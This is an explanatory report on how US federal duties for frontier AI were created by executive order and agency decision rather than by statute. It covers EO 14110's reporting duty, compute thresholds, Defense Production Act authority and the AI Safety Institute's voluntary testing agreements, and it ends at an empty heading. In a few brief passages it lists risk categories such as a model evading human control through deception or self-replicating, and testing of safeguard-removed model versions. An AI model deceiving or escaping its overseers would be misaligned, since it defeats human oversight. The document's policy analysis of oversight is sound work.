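# US frontier AI duties made by executive order, and what a statute would change

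## How executive orders, agency rules and statutes differ, and how long each lasts

Since 2023, presidents and government departments have created most US federal duties concerning the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, while Congress has enacted very few. President Joe Biden signed an order in October 2023 that required developers to report their largest training runs, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, but bills to write the institute into law failed in 2024. An order that Trump signed in June 2026 relies on companies to participate voluntarily. Further bills were before Congress in early December 2026.

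How long a frontier AI duty lasts depends partly on politics and partly on the legal instrument that creates it. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature. A statute is a law that Congress passes with the president's signature or over a veto. It stays in force until another statute repeals it or it expires under its own terms.

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A model that qualified in 2023 is far behind today, so a duty on frontier models covers different systems each year. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on a mass scale, for example from biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control of AI systems. Many federal offices do work that involves this risk, which raises the problem of *diffuse responsibility*, in which none of the offices involved has to act on a risk or answer for failing to.

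A *mandate* is a duty on a named official, agency or company, together with the legal authority for it. A lease can assign a similar duty for the smoke alarm in an apartment building's shared stairwell. The landlord, the management company and the tenants can all hear the alarm chirp, and any of them could change the battery. If the lease names nobody, the battery can stay dead for months without anyone breaking a promise. A lease that gives the job to the management company does not guarantee a working alarm, but after a fire everyone knows who was responsible for it.

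### What a president can order, and what needs Congress

An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue these orders, though nobody seriously disputes that they may. An order has the force of law only if it draws on a power the president already holds, either from the Constitution or from an act of Congress, according to *Executive Orders*, a legal introduction from the Congressional Research Service (Richards, 2021).

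The constitutional powers mostly concern the military and foreign affairs. Harry Truman relied on his authority as commander in chief when he desegregated the armed forces in 1948. Orders on domestic matters usually rely on power Congress has delegated. Richards cites the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president put national defense contracts ahead of other business and allocate materials. In April 2020, during the pandemic, Trump invoked it by executive order to keep meat and poultry plants running and delegated the power to the secretary of agriculture. The act also includes a power to demand information from industry, which Biden used for the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, his 2023 order on AI.

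Much of what presidents order requires no power over private parties. For example, a president can tell a department to write a report, convene a task force, change how it buys software or start work on a regulation.

An executive order cannot give the president power over companies that neither the Constitution nor a statute provides. The president's power to decide which companies the government contracts with is also limited. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred contracts with employers who permanently replaced striking workers. A president also cannot spend money that Congress has not provided, or attach new conditions to money that it has. Trump ordered agencies to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Another appeals court held in 2018 that the order was unconstitutional because the spending power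 belongs to Congress, which had not delegated it.

Courts decide such cases with a test from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The companies sued and the Supreme Court ruled for them. The part of the decision that later courts use most is a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who measured the president's power by what Congress had done:

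- If Congress has authorized the action, openly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest and courts presume the action valid.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. A long practice that Congress knew about and tolerated can help the president.
- If the action conflicts with what Congress has said or plainly meant, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" and survives only where the Constitution gives the matter to the president alone.

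Truman's seizure of the steel mills failed because Congress had in 1947 rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes and had provided other methods, which he did not use. An executive order requiring AI companies to obtain a license before training a model, without a statute to support it, would at best fall in the "zone of twilight," where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The majority opinion in *Youngstown* would also weigh against the order, because it rejected the idea that the president is a lawmaker.

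When Congress has delegated a power, the dispute is over how far the delegation reaches. Richards uses *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) to show how much a statute's wording matters. The immigration statute in that case let the president suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" for as long as he thought necessary, and the Supreme Court relied on that language to uphold a broad travel ban. The case also concerned national security and foreign affairs, where courts defer to presidents more than they do in domestic matters. An AI order that stretches an old statute about industrial supply is not certain to have either advantage.

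### A ladder of instruments

Arranging the instruments by how hard they are to undo gives a ladder. The speeds are rough.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | By what steps | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Either side | Stop taking part | At once |
| Departmental decision | The head of the department, a successor, or the president by instruction | A new memo or directive | Days |
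| Executive order | The same president or any later one; Congress, where the order uses delegated power | A new order; for Congress, a statute | One day for a president |
| Final regulation | The agency that issued it; Congress | A new rulemaking; for Congress, a statute or a special resolution | Often a year or more |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | A new statute | Years, if ever |

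Courts can also strike down any of the last four on the ladder, but only someone with a concrete injury can sue, and a suit takes time. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how agencies act, does not apply to the president directly, so challengers often sue the agency that carries out an order rather than challenge the order itself.

A new president can revoke an executive order without anyone's consent or a waiting period. Richards traces one small dispute through four presidencies. In April 1992, George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Each of the three revocations came within about a month of the president taking office. More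 recently, 21 of the 42 executive orders that Biden signed in his first 100 days were aimed directly at revoking actions of the Trump administration, according to Ballotpedia's *Summary of Trump's first term executive orders on the administrative state* (2024).

Congress can pass a bill to reverse an order that rests on delegated power, but a president who likes the order can veto the bill. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution, a scholar of executive orders says that Congress does not often reverse them directly through legislation. Members of Congress can also push back in other ways, such as holding up nominations or cutting off a program's money.

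To turn an executive order into a regulation, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, and issue a final text with its reasons. Repealing the rule requires the same steps, and a court can throw out the repeal if the reasons are poor. Congress can cancel a recent rule more easily under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires only simple majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. A rule that has only been proposed binds no one, and the agency can withdraw it without a new rulemaking or leave it unfinished.

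An agency can also regulate only where a statute authorizes it, so the two more durable instruments, agency rules and statutes, both depend on Congress. Without a new law, a president who wants a lasting rule on frontier models has to find an existing statute that authorizes it.

The ranking of executive orders, agency rules and statutes reflects how long they last, not how strongly they bind. An executive order that uses the Defense Production Act can bind a company as firmly as a regulation while it stands. If a president revokes the order, the statutory power remains, but no one has to use it. A statute that says an agency "may" do something can remain in force for decades without the agency ever doing it. A lasting duty therefore needs both a durable instrument and wording that requires someone to act.

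### Why an office can have money and no law of its own

Congress decides separately whether an office should exist and whether to pay for it. An *authorization* is a statute that creates an office or program, gives it duties and permits funding for it. An *appropriation* is a statute that provides the money, usually for one year. Different committees write the two kinds of statute.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of authorization. Broad enabling legislation creates an agency or program and sets guidelines for how it operates, often with no end date. An authorization of appropriations is guidance to the committees that control spending on how much money to provide, and it commonly expires after a few years.

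A program can continue after its authorization expires if Congress still funds it. The rules of both chambers discourage spending on programs that lack a current authorization, but members can waive these internal rules or not invoke them, and an appropriation that passes anyway is valid law. The practice is routine enough that the Congressional Budget Office sends Congress an annual list of programs that have money for the current year and an expired authorization. Congress sometimes adds a stricter limit called a *sunset*, a clause that ends the statute or program itself on a set date unless Congress renews it.

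An office can also run without ever having had its own authorization. A cabinet secretary usually has general legal powers to organize a department, assign staff and spend its existing budget on its existing purposes. The secretary can use these powers to open a new office, and the appropriations committees may later set aside money for it by name. The AI Safety Institute began this way.

Richards describes Supreme Court decisions of 1937 and 1947 in which the justices treated appropriations that acknowledged a presidential reorganization as Congress's acceptance of it. This ratification settles whether the president had authority to act, but a line in one year's spending bill is weak ground for saying that a later president must keep the arrangement going. An office funded this way has a budget until the end of the fiscal year, but no statute lists what it must do, and the next spending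 bill can leave it out.

### How long executive orders last

Most executive orders are never formally revoked. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky counted roughly 1,600 revocations among some 6,500 orders from 1937 to early 2021, or about a quarter. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents change existing orders, reports that presidents altered half of the orders from 1949 to 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, and some orders fall into more than one of these groups.

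These averages pool orders on everything from sanctions to office closings, so evidence on which orders get revoked is more useful. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) used survival analysis to estimate what affected an executive order's risk of revocation between 1937 and 2013. The data supported Thrower's theory that how long an order lasts depends both on fixed features, such as its legal basis and the politics when the president signed it, and on the later political climate.

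According to Knowt's *Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity*, a set of study notes on the article, orders from periods of divided government had a 20% lower risk of revocation, and orders with statutory authority a 30% lower risk. The risk rose under a president with opposing views. These percentages are second-hand, and a reanalysis by Lowande and Poznansky is a stronger reason to treat them with caution. When they rebuilt the data, they found missing revocations and 65 orders that the original files credited to the wrong revoking president. The results were broadly similar after they corrected these errors, but not when they changed the control variables. Depending on the controls, each of the main factors could have a positive effect, a negative effect or no clear effect. Disagreement between the president who signed the order and the one now in office was the most consistent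 factor.

A single order also accounts for about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. Ronald Reagan signed it in 1986, revoking more than 360 earlier orders that the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Formal revocation is therefore an imperfect measure of how long orders last. An order can remain formally in force long after anyone has stopped carrying it out, and a revocation can simply remove an order that was no longer in use.

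For AI, the finding about disagreement matters most. Executive Order 14110 had both features that are supposed to protect an order: Biden signed it under divided government, and its reporting duty rested on a statute. It still lasted less than fifteen months, because the next president opposed it. One case doesn't disprove an average effect, but a high risk under a hostile successor remains substantial even after a 30% reduction.

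An order's chance of surviving also depends on what it does. Lowande and Poznansky sorted orders by whether their results are hard to reverse, as when a president transfers land or blocks property, and found that presidents were less likely to revoke the hard-to-reverse ones in the following term. They counted most delegations of authority and most task forces as easy to reverse, but a new body that spends money and performs a new function could count as hard. By that reasoning, a president should be more likely to revoke a reporting duty, which leaves little behind except the reports, than to close a testing institute with staff and equipment.

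### How long agencies last

The best figures on agencies come from the political scientist David Lewis. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, set out to test the old belief that government agencies never die. He listed the administrative agencies that came into being between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory commissions and a few other types, and recorded when each one ended. Of 426 agencies, 251 were gone before the end of 1997. (The article prints this as 62%; the correct share is 59%.)

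He estimated that, in any given year, agencies Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as agencies the executive branch created. The risk rose by about 67% under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. A change from one party holding both the White House and Congress to the other party holding both more than tripled the risk.

A second article by Lewis, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), measured how long agencies last. The median agency in the data lasted ten years. Creation by statute raised the probability of surviving fifteen years by 0.10 to 0.15, and of surviving fifty years by 0.2 to 0.3. The model's coefficient for statutory creation is 0.49, so a statute multiplies an agency's typical lifetime by about 1.6 (*e*^0.49), other things being equal.

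Several other design features had larger coefficients. The coefficient was 1.16 (a factor of about 3.2) for requiring that appointees come from both parties, and 1.41 (a factor of about 4.1) for exemption from normal White House budget review. The features overlap and few agencies have them, so the exact sizes are somewhat uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that an AI office created by statute would last longer if the statute also limited the president's control over it.

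Lewis offers two reasons why agencies created by statute last longer. Ending one usually takes another statute, which is slow and hard to pass. Statutory agencies also have supporters on both the authorizing and appropriations committees, while an agency created by executive action can usually count only on the appropriators. Statutory agencies still lasted longer after Lewis controlled for the type of work an agency did, its size and whether government was divided at its creation. These controls make it less likely that the difference arises because Congress writes laws for agencies that already have strong backing and would last anyway. They don't rule it out, since agencies aren't assigned to statutes at random.

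These numbers should be applied to AI with care, because the data stop in 1997 and include no body whose subject changes as fast as frontier models do. The data also track organizations rather than duties. Four narcotics agencies disappeared when the Drug Enforcement Administration was created, and Lewis counts such endings like any other, although the work continued with more federal commitment. Conversely, he does not count a change of name as an ending, and an office that kept its staff and budget line but lost the task it was founded to do would appear in his data as a survivor.

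## The duty to report large AI training runs, 2023 to January 2025

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, relied on a statute, put a named cabinet secretary in charge, and led to a draft regulation within a year. Trump still ended it with one signature on his first day back in office.

### Who had to report, and what

The order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to require reports from two groups, but did not itself impose that duty directly on companies, according to its text in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal.

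The duty applied mainly to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), worked across many subjects, and performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's examples of these tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and use of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards to a model did not take it outside the definition.

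These companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's *weights*, the file of learned numbers that lets anyone who copies it run the model, and how the company guarded them
- the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers try to get dangerous behavior out of a model, and what the company had done in response

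The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report tests on four subjects only if they had run any: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence events, and self-replication.

Section 4.2 also did not give Commerce the power to delay a training run or a release. If a report described a model that could help build a biological weapon, the section did not require any official to act on it.

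The other group was companies and individuals who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's location and computing power.

Under a related part of section 4.2, American cloud providers would have to report foreign customers training large models. Biden based that part on emergency powers over foreign cyberattacks, not on the Defense Production Act, as he explained in his message to Congress, published by the U.S. House of Representatives as *House Document 118-75*.

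### What 10^26 operations means

The secretary of commerce was supposed to decide which models and clusters were large enough to be reported, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. The order set interim thresholds, and in 2024 Commerce proposed adjusting them.

| What triggers a report | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
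|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | One data center, network links over 100 gigabits a second, theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second | Links over 300 gigabits a second, maximum above 10^20, no single-site condition |

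An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, could perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision then usual for training. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so 40% of the maximum, or 4 × 10^14, is a reasonable working figure. For a company with 100,000 of these chips:

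100,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The cluster threshold corresponds to roughly the same machine, since 100,000 chips that can each perform at most 10^15 operations per second have a combined maximum of 10^20. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, so 100 chips would reach it in the same 29 days. A university laboratory could afford that, but in 2023 only a handful of companies could afford to reach the general threshold.

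The amount of computation used in training is a crude measure of a model's danger, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. But it is useful because a company can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The general threshold was high for its time. The Commerce Department wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so at first the duty mostly concerned companies' plans for future training.

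### From a survey to a proposed rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and studies defense industries, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The survey went out on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline.

Under the bureau's existing regulations for surveys of this kind, nobody has to respond until the bureau issues a survey, as the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains. The reporting duty therefore bound the secretary but no company for its first 88 days, and after that it bound the companies the bureau knew to ask.

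The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish the answers to the survey unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. The public therefore cannot tell what the government learned from the survey or whether anyone used it.

Commerce then tried to make the reporting regular and automatic. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a press release of September 9, it announced a mandatory requirement for leading developers and cloud providers. The full proposal appeared two days later in the Federal Register (2024). It would have worked like this:

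1. Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months.
2. The bureau would send the company detailed questions, which it had to answer within 30 days.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
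4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm that each quarter, and could stop after seven such quarters in a row.

The questions would have covered the three subjects in the order, plus "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security. Commerce presented this fourth item as a requirement of the order, but section 4.2 does not include it. The addition would have let the bureau ask about almost anything a model could do.

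Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology firms. It estimated the total reporting work at 5,000 hours a year. If all 15 had to report, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The public had until October 11, 2024 to comment. Trump won the presidential election less than four weeks later, and Commerce never issued a final rule.

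### What ended in January 2025 and what did not

Executive Order 14148 of January 20, 2025 revoked Biden's AI order along with dozens of other orders and memoranda (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, Frazier (2025) wrote that this fulfilled a campaign promise. He also noted that Trump left in place, for the moment, a Biden order from the same month on energy for data centers, perhaps because it would help the industry grow.

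The secretary's duties to require reports and to keep the thresholds up to date ended that day. Because the rule was still only a proposal, companies had no quarterly reports to file. In a separate memorandum of January 20, the White House also told agencies not to issue new rules until a Trump appointee had reviewed them.

Officials had to decide separately what to do with the work agencies had already done under Biden's order. Under Executive Order 14179 of January 23, the president's advisers on science, AI and national security were to review all of it. They and the agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of American dominance in AI. If they could not do so at once, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The order also called for an AI action plan within 180 days and gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two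 memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had created by its own decision, remained open.

Revoking the order could not undo work already finished under it. The government already had companies' answers to the January 2024 survey. NIST had published its guide to the risks of generative AI, and Commerce had published the report the order called for on models with freely available weights. A published guide stays useful after the order is revoked, but information about training plans goes out of date within months, so the reporting duty left little of lasting value once the reports stopped.

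The legal power to demand the information also survived. Congress gave it to the president in the Defense Production Act, and Barack Obama delegated it to Commerce in a 2012 order that Trump's January orders did not revoke. Commerce still conducts industrial surveys. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, Commerce and the Pentagon were preparing to survey about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing for defense. While the act remains in force, the secretary could send AI developers a new survey without a new order from the president, though section 4.2 stopped requiring the secretary to do so on January 20, 2025.

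### Whether the Defense Production Act could support the duty

Biden relied on section 705 of the act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer or enforce the act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

In the proposed rule, Commerce argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that more capable models could improve all of these products. Commerce said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defense work. It also needed to know about dangerous capabilities, so that the defense industry could prepare in case foreign adversaries or terrorists used such models.

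A study of any defense supplier would cover most of this. The part about dangerous capabilities goes further, since it concerns what a product might do to the public as well as whether the military can get enough of it. Commerce could point to the act's definition of "national defense", which includes homeland security. Critics could reply that almost any hazard would then justify permanent reporting.

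Twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, argued against the order on legal grounds in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the Utah Attorney General's summary, they argued that the act lets a president order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology. They also warned, according to Fox News, which quoted the letter, that federal control over AI could be used for political ends, such as censoring a model's answers in the name of fighting "disinformation".

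A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, argued that concerns about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs had driven the order, while the statute it used was a Cold War law about defense. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, pointed out that Section 705 belongs to Title VII of the act, a collection of supporting powers, and argued that using the section to govern frontier models went against the marginal role Congress had intended for it.

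Other supporters of revocation worried more about the economy. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order as a danger to innovation. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* warned that investors face a serious risk if a president alone can decide that an industry is tied to national defense and restrict it. The group wanted Congress to define the act's uses more narrowly and to approve new interpretations. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, blames administrations of both parties for turning a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention.

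The argument about cost is weak against section 4.2 alone, because few companies had to report and Commerce expected them to spend little time on it. It is stronger as an objection to what reporting might lead to, or to the whole order, which covered far more than frontier models.

The act probably authorized the January 2024 survey, because it mentions industry studies and the bureau had long conducted them. Quarterly reports with no end date are harder to justify because they look more like supervision. A court would also have interpreted the act for itself, since the Supreme Court had ruled in June 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on this use of the act.

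Some lawyers who favored more oversight also thought the act could support only part of what they wanted. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the act among the most promising existing powers, but concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. The National Taxpayers Union, which wanted less regulation, also thought Congress should decide.

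The act might reach much further than reporting. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, judged that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, which lets the president compel companies to accept and perform contracts. Republicans had called Biden's reporting requirement, a much milder use of the act, "overreach". Rozenshtein also observed that Biden's use of the act makes it harder for a company to argue that the law does not cover AI. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week.

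### How much longer a final rule would have lasted

If Commerce had put its reporting rule into effect by the end of 2024, the first quarterly notices would have been due on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office. Revoking Biden's order would not by itself have cancelled the rule, which also cited the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation as its authority.

If agencies had finished the reporting rule proposed in September 2024, the new Congress could have cancelled it quickly. The Congressional Review Act allowed Congress to strike down rules finished since August 2024, and Republicans controlled both chambers. The Act also bars an agency from issuing a "substantially the same" rule unless a later statute allows it. A future president would then have found the reporting duty harder to bring back than if Biden had left it as an order.

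Commerce could also have repealed the rule itself, perhaps within a few months, which is faster than usual for an agency. The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from the Administrative Procedure Act and generally requires only 30 days of public comment.

The administration could also have left the rule in place and ignored it. A company's only automatic duty was to send an email each quarter. It had to report anything substantive, such as its security measures and test results, only if the bureau sent it questions. The secretary could also have raised the thresholds until no company met them. Executive Order 14179's instruction to grant exemptions supported not applying the rule. A lawsuit to force enforcement would probably have failed, since courts generally presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule.

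In the last days of the Biden administration, on January 15, 2025, Commerce published another AI rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips. The Trump administration declined to enforce its new requirements, according to BTW Media's *US Withdraws Proposed Rule on AI Chip Export Controls*, but the formal repeal remained unfinished. In March 2026 Commerce withdrew a related final rule from White House review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

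A final reporting rule might therefore have remained law for a few months to more than a year after January 2025. It would probably have produced useful reports for much less time, perhaps only for the January quarter. Its main advantage would have been that, if nobody had repealed it, a later administration that wanted the reports could have started sending questions again.

The rule would also have depended on the Defense Production Act, most of which expires periodically unless Congress renews it. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the provisions that are exempt from expiring, and the power to demand information is not among them. Congress let the act lapse in October and November 2025. During the lapse, agencies could not issue new contracts that used the act to put defense work first, though they could arguably continue with existing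 ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Because a reporting rule is not a contract, companies that would have owed a quarterly notice on October 15, 2025, during the lapse, could have argued that no law required them to send it.

Congress has since renewed the Defense Production Act for short periods, first to January 30, 2026 and then to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026. The House passed the final bill 370–48 on September 1, and Trump signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

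As of early December 2026, the act is therefore in force until December 11. A separate bill would amend it and extend it by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. In late November, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had to pass either full-year spending bills or another stopgap by the same date. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, so another extension is likely, but the act could briefly lapse again.

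## The US AI Safety Institute and its two renamings

The duty to report training runs was based on a specific power in a statute and lasted less than fifteen months. The US AI Safety Institute, which no act of Congress created, is still open three years after its founding and now has its third name. But most of the duties a president gave it are gone, and what remains depends largely on the commerce secretary and the White House.

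### How Commerce set up the institute

The Commerce Department announced the institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The department placed the institute inside NIST, its standards and measurement agency, and gave it the lead in the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models" (Department of Commerce, 2023). The institute would also help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content.

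Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo did not need Congress to open the institute. The executive order had given her department a list of AI tasks, and she had a cabinet secretary's ordinary power to open an office to do them. She also picked the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

The best clue to the institute's legal basis is the last line of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice inviting companies, universities and nonprofits to join a research group attached to the institute. Strictly, the line covers the consortium and not the whole institute. It cites three parts of Title 15 of the US Code:

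- Section 272 sets out NIST's general functions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists it under the agency's basic authority.
- Section 3710a lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research agreements. The laboratory and an outside organization pool staff, equipment or data, but the laboratory does not pay the other side.
- Section 278h-1 deals with AI standards. It belongs to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law inside a defense bill that Trump had vetoed for unrelated reasons.

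Section 278h-1 comes closest to the institute's work, but it makes the most relevant activities optional. In the text printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, NIST "shall" advance frameworks and standards for AI and "shall" support guidelines for trustworthy systems and for detecting bias. NIST's director "may" support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, sign research agreements, and set up testbeds for finding vulnerabilities.

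In this section, Congress allows NIST to test frontier models, but none of the duties it imposes requires NIST to examine one. The section also does not mention a safety institute.

### Why revoking the order did not close it

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the institute's future looked doubtful. It had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). It was closely tied to the order politically. Commerce had announced the institute under the heading "At the Direction of President Biden", and NIST (2023) called it part of NIST's response to the order.

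Legally, the institute depended much less on Biden's order. The Conference Board, a business research group, pointed out that week that the institute had "a separate legal foundation". Revoking the order cancelled the work it had given Commerce and NIST, but left in place the commerce secretary's power to run an office in NIST and the statutes that let NIST study AI.

This was still weak protection. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, chose to keep the institute, but he could have closed it with a memo, on the same authority Raimondo had used to open it.

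### Testing by agreement

The institute has never had the power to demand access to a model. It works through agreements with developers, and it announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. FedScoop reported that these covered evaluation before and after a model's public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

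Under the newer agreements, developers may hand over versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A released model normally refuses dangerous requests, so testers can't see how much it could have done. With a version that doesn't refuse, they can see what someone might get out of the model after stealing it or bypassing its safeguards.

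A company breaks no statute if it declines to share a model or releases one before the testers finish. The terms can also change with the companies' consent and no public process, as happened with the 2024 agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed. NIST has renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025, according to the copy of NIST's text in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the purpose as fitting the agreements to "Trump administration priorities".

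Even so, these agreements have done better than the mandatory reports. They survived a change of president, and the number of companies grew from two to five, most likely because both sides wanted them. But depending on willingness limits the agreements, because a company might stop wanting one just when it has a model that worries the testers.

### The role that Biden assigned in October 2024

The *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which President Biden issued on October 24, 2024, gave the institute the strongest mandate it ever had. Like an executive order, such a memorandum lasts until a president withdraws it.

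Biden made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers. He also told the Commerce Department to build "an enduring capability" to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. The Department of Energy remained responsible for nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was to run classified tests of cyber threats.

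Some of these tasks had deadlines. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek to test at least two frontier models before release and to publish guidance for developers on measuring and managing risks. Within 270 days, and at least once a year after that, it was to send the president a report through the national security adviser. The report had to summarize what the tests found, whether the institute thought any fixes were necessary, how well the fixes worked, and whether the testing methods were good enough.

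The memorandum also required any agency that ran or funded AI safety tests to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to rules on classified material. One office would then have seen nearly all of the government's evidence on dangerous capabilities. A named official would have received that office's conclusions, so after a disaster people could have asked who had read them. The memorandum did not require the president or anyone else to act on them.

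The deadlines fell on April 22 and July 21, 2025, after Trump took office. Biden had not required anyone to publish the yearly report, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the institute ever wrote one.

During the transition, the Institute for Law & AI noted that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day, but that national security policy tends to carry over between administrations. The memorandum stayed formally in force for more than sixteen months of his term. On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about how the military and the intelligence agencies adopt AI. He addressed it to fifteen officials, not including the commerce secretary, and the text never mentions the safety institute.

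| The institute's role in the 2024 memorandum | Nearest counterpart in the 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|
| Main point of contact for AI developers | The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA seek security partnerships with willing companies |
| Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | Those partnerships may include joint red-team exercises |
| Issue guidance and benchmarks for testing | The NSA and the intelligence director write test methods for national security |
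| Tell developers when an agency finds a seriously dangerous capability | None |
| Receive other agencies' safety test results within 30 days | None |
| Report to the president at least once a year | None |

Some of the institute's old role survived because a commerce secretary can maintain it alone. Lutnick had already made the institute industry's main point of contact in 2025, in wording close to Biden's, and testing continues under the agreements. But the secretary cannot order the Pentagon to hand over its test results or commit the White House to receiving a yearly report, so those duties needed the backing of a president or Congress.

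### A new name and a new mission

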